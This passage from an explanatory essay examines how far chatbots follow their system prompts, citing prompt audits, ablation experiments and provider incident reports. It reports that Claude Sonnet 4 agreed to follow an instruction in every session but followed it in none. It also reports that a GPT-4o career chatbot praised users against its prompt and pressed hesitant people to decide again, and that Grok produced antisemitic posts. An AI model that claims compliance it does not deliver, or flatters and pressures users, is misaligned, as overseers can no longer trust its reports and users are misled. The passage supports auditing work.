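Instructions may describe a tool that does not work, because a provider can switch off a tool and leave its description in place. Patsakis and colleagues therefore refer to the abilities they found in prompts as described abilities. They sorted these into 13 groups, such as web search, running code and generating images, and found 12 of the groups in prompts from each of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Prompts also contain details that go out of date, such as web addresses, dates and the names of models. A leaked prompt for Claude Cowork mentions 15 model identifiers, any of which Anthropic might later withdraw.

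A model may also fail to follow a rule, sometimes because that rule conflicts with another. Of the 407 prompts, 286 contain both instructions to be brief and instructions to give long or thorough answers. These may apply to different situations, but where they conflict, the text alone doesn't show which one the model will follow.

Asking a chatbot whether it will follow a rule doesn't help much, because the answer is still a self-report. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) tested six models on a task involving 50 files, with an instruction about how to carry it out. In more than 90% of sessions without any special framing, the models agreed to follow the instruction. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed in all ten of its sessions but followed the instruction in none. Sonnet 4 dates from 2025, and newer models may do better.

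Software outside the prompt can matter just as much. In April 2026 Anthropic traced complaints about the quality of Claude Code to three changes. A user with a perfect copy of the system prompt could have found at most one of them, an instruction to be less wordy, which the company added on 16 April and removed four days later. The others were a change to the default reasoning effort and a bug in how the program stored data from earlier in a session.

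InfoQ (2026) describes an independent audit by Stella Laurenzo of 6,852 Claude Code session files, which found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code first. Such records can show that a product's behaviour has changed, but not which of several overlapping changes was responsible.

### An audit of a chatbot against its own prompt

To find out whether a chatbot follows its instructions, researchers need the real prompt and many real conversations. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2026) used both. Its data came from a trial in which young adults spent four days thinking about their careers. Some talked to a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, while others answered nearly the same questions in a written survey. The chatbot conversations contained 17,930 messages, 9,317 of them from the chatbot. Two people labelled a sample of the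 messages, and language models whose labels agreed well with theirs then labelled all the messages.

The trial had two rounds with different participants, and the prompt was rewritten for the second. The new prompt limited replies to one or two sentences, and 72% of replies complied. The chatbot used its scripted endings in 98% of sessions. Rules about its manner were much less effective. The prompt told it to ask gently challenging questions, but it challenged people in only about 1% of its messages, about as often as in the first round, when the prompt hadn't asked for challenges.

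The prompt also told the chatbot not to be overly agreeable or automatically validate everything. It praised or reassured people in 51.7% of its messages. This breaks the instruction less clearly, because the chatbot did it in only about half of its messages, and about 40% of the cases in the labelled sample were brief openers such as "Great". The 1% figure for challenges also depends on the definition, since the researchers counted a message as a challenge only if the chatbot raised a doubt that the user hadn't already mentioned. But even a much looser definition would have to include many more messages before the chatbot appeared to be following the instruction.

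Nepal and colleagues conclude that the chatbot largely followed rules that can be checked by counting. Their figures include at least one possible exception. The first prompt required at least 15 responses from the user in each session, but users sent an average of 9.2 messages. The chatbot may have broken this rule less often than the average suggests, because users could stop early and one message could answer several questions.

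The chatbot also did things that a reader of its prompt would probably not have predicted. People were supposed to make each decision in the survey once, but the chatbot often asked again when they hesitated. The rules that the researchers compare side by side include no instruction to repeat the question. Doubt about their careers at the end was highest among the people the chatbot pressed most often. This doesn't prove that the pressure caused the doubt, because people who were already unsure may have given the chatbot more reason to ask again.

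The study shows that a chatbot can ignore a rule in nearly every conversation without any sign of this in its replies. But it tested only one chatbot with one purpose, running on GPT-4o, which is now an old model, so it doesn't show how often a current ChatGPT or Claude follows its prompt.

### Removing a line to see what changes

An audit can show that a chatbot does what its prompt says, but the chatbot might have behaved that way without the instruction. To find out, someone has to remove the line, keep everything else the same, and compare the results over many conversations. Researchers call this an ablation. For the WhatsApp note about regulators, the effect would be

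P(reply mentions a regulator | note removed) − P(reply mentions a regulator | note present).

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the chatbot mentions a regulator in 20% of its replies to locked-out users without the note and in 5% with it. In 100 conversations of each kind, a tester would expect about 20 mentions without the note and five with it, a difference that chance would rarely produce. In ten of each kind, the tester would expect about two mentions without the note and one or none with it, which would be very weak evidence that the note had an effect. If the chatbot never mentioned regulators even without the note, finding no mentions with it would not be evidence that the note had worked.

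The tester also has to check what else the line contains. If Oakhill deletes Fern's rule about the spring sale, Fern has no information about the sale and still won't mention it. The test would show no difference, even though Fern may have been following the rule. Oakhill would have to remove only the ban on mentioning the sale and leave in the fact that a sale is coming.

*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) includes a small example of an ablation. The prompt asked how long it would take workers to finish a puzzle, and the researchers removed one part of the prompt at a time.

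| Part removed | Five answers | Share that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | |
| The size of the puzzle and the workers' speeds | 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 20% |
| The requirement to convert the units | 60, 60, 60, 60, 30 | 100% |
| An instruction to report less than the calculated value | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0% |

The instruction in the last row was in the prompt and apparently did nothing, but five runs are very few. If removing the line changed the answer 45% of the time, five unchanged answers in a row would still turn up about once in 20 tries. The instruction also seems to have had some effect in another setting, because the one answer of 30 in the row above came from a model that followed it. The second row can mislead in the opposite way. Without the puzzle's size and the workers' speeds there was nothing to calculate, but the model made small guesses that mostly happened to match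 the original answer.

Providers can run such tests on their own products. After Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025, xAI reported that a software change had added outdated instructions to Grok's context for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. The company then ran ablations and identified three lines as responsible. One was the line about not being afraid to offend people. According to the statement quoted by Willison (2025), the other two told Grok to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and to reply like a human. Someone checking the prompt for offensive instructions would probably have passed over both, but a chatbot told to match the tone of a hateful post may well write another one.

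Testing can easily miss an instruction's effect. Anthropic tested Claude Code's instruction to be less wordy for several weeks and found no loss of quality. It found a 3% drop on one test only later, when it used a wider range of tests and removed lines from the prompt one at a time. InfoQ reports that Anthropic now plans to run broader tests for every change to a system prompt.

Anthropic later cut Claude Code's prompt by 80% and reported no loss on its coding tests for its newest models. If so, most of the prompt had no measurable effect on how well those models wrote code. The removed text may still have affected things that coding tests don't measure, such as tone or how often the program asked for permission.

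Outsiders can also run experiments of this kind when a provider publishes its prompt. *Don't Change My View* (2025) compared the Grok 4 prompt that xAI had put on GitHub with a copy rewritten to favour a conservative Christian worldview. The researchers had developed their method for detecting ideological bias on short invented prompts, and they report that it also worked on this much longer real one. They compared only one pair of prompts and introduced the bias deliberately, so the result shows that large changes to a prompt are detectable but provides little evidence about the effect of any particular sentence xAI wrote.

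Outsiders who don't control a chatbot's prompt can measure its behaviour but not explain it. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) asked Grok 3 and Grok 4.3 the same questions about abortion while varying the political identity of the supposed user. Grok 3 took a position in at most 8% of its answers to the opening question and the first follow-up, and Grok 4.3 was more willing to answer conservatives. The researchers could not tell whether xAI intended the change or it was a side effect of training.
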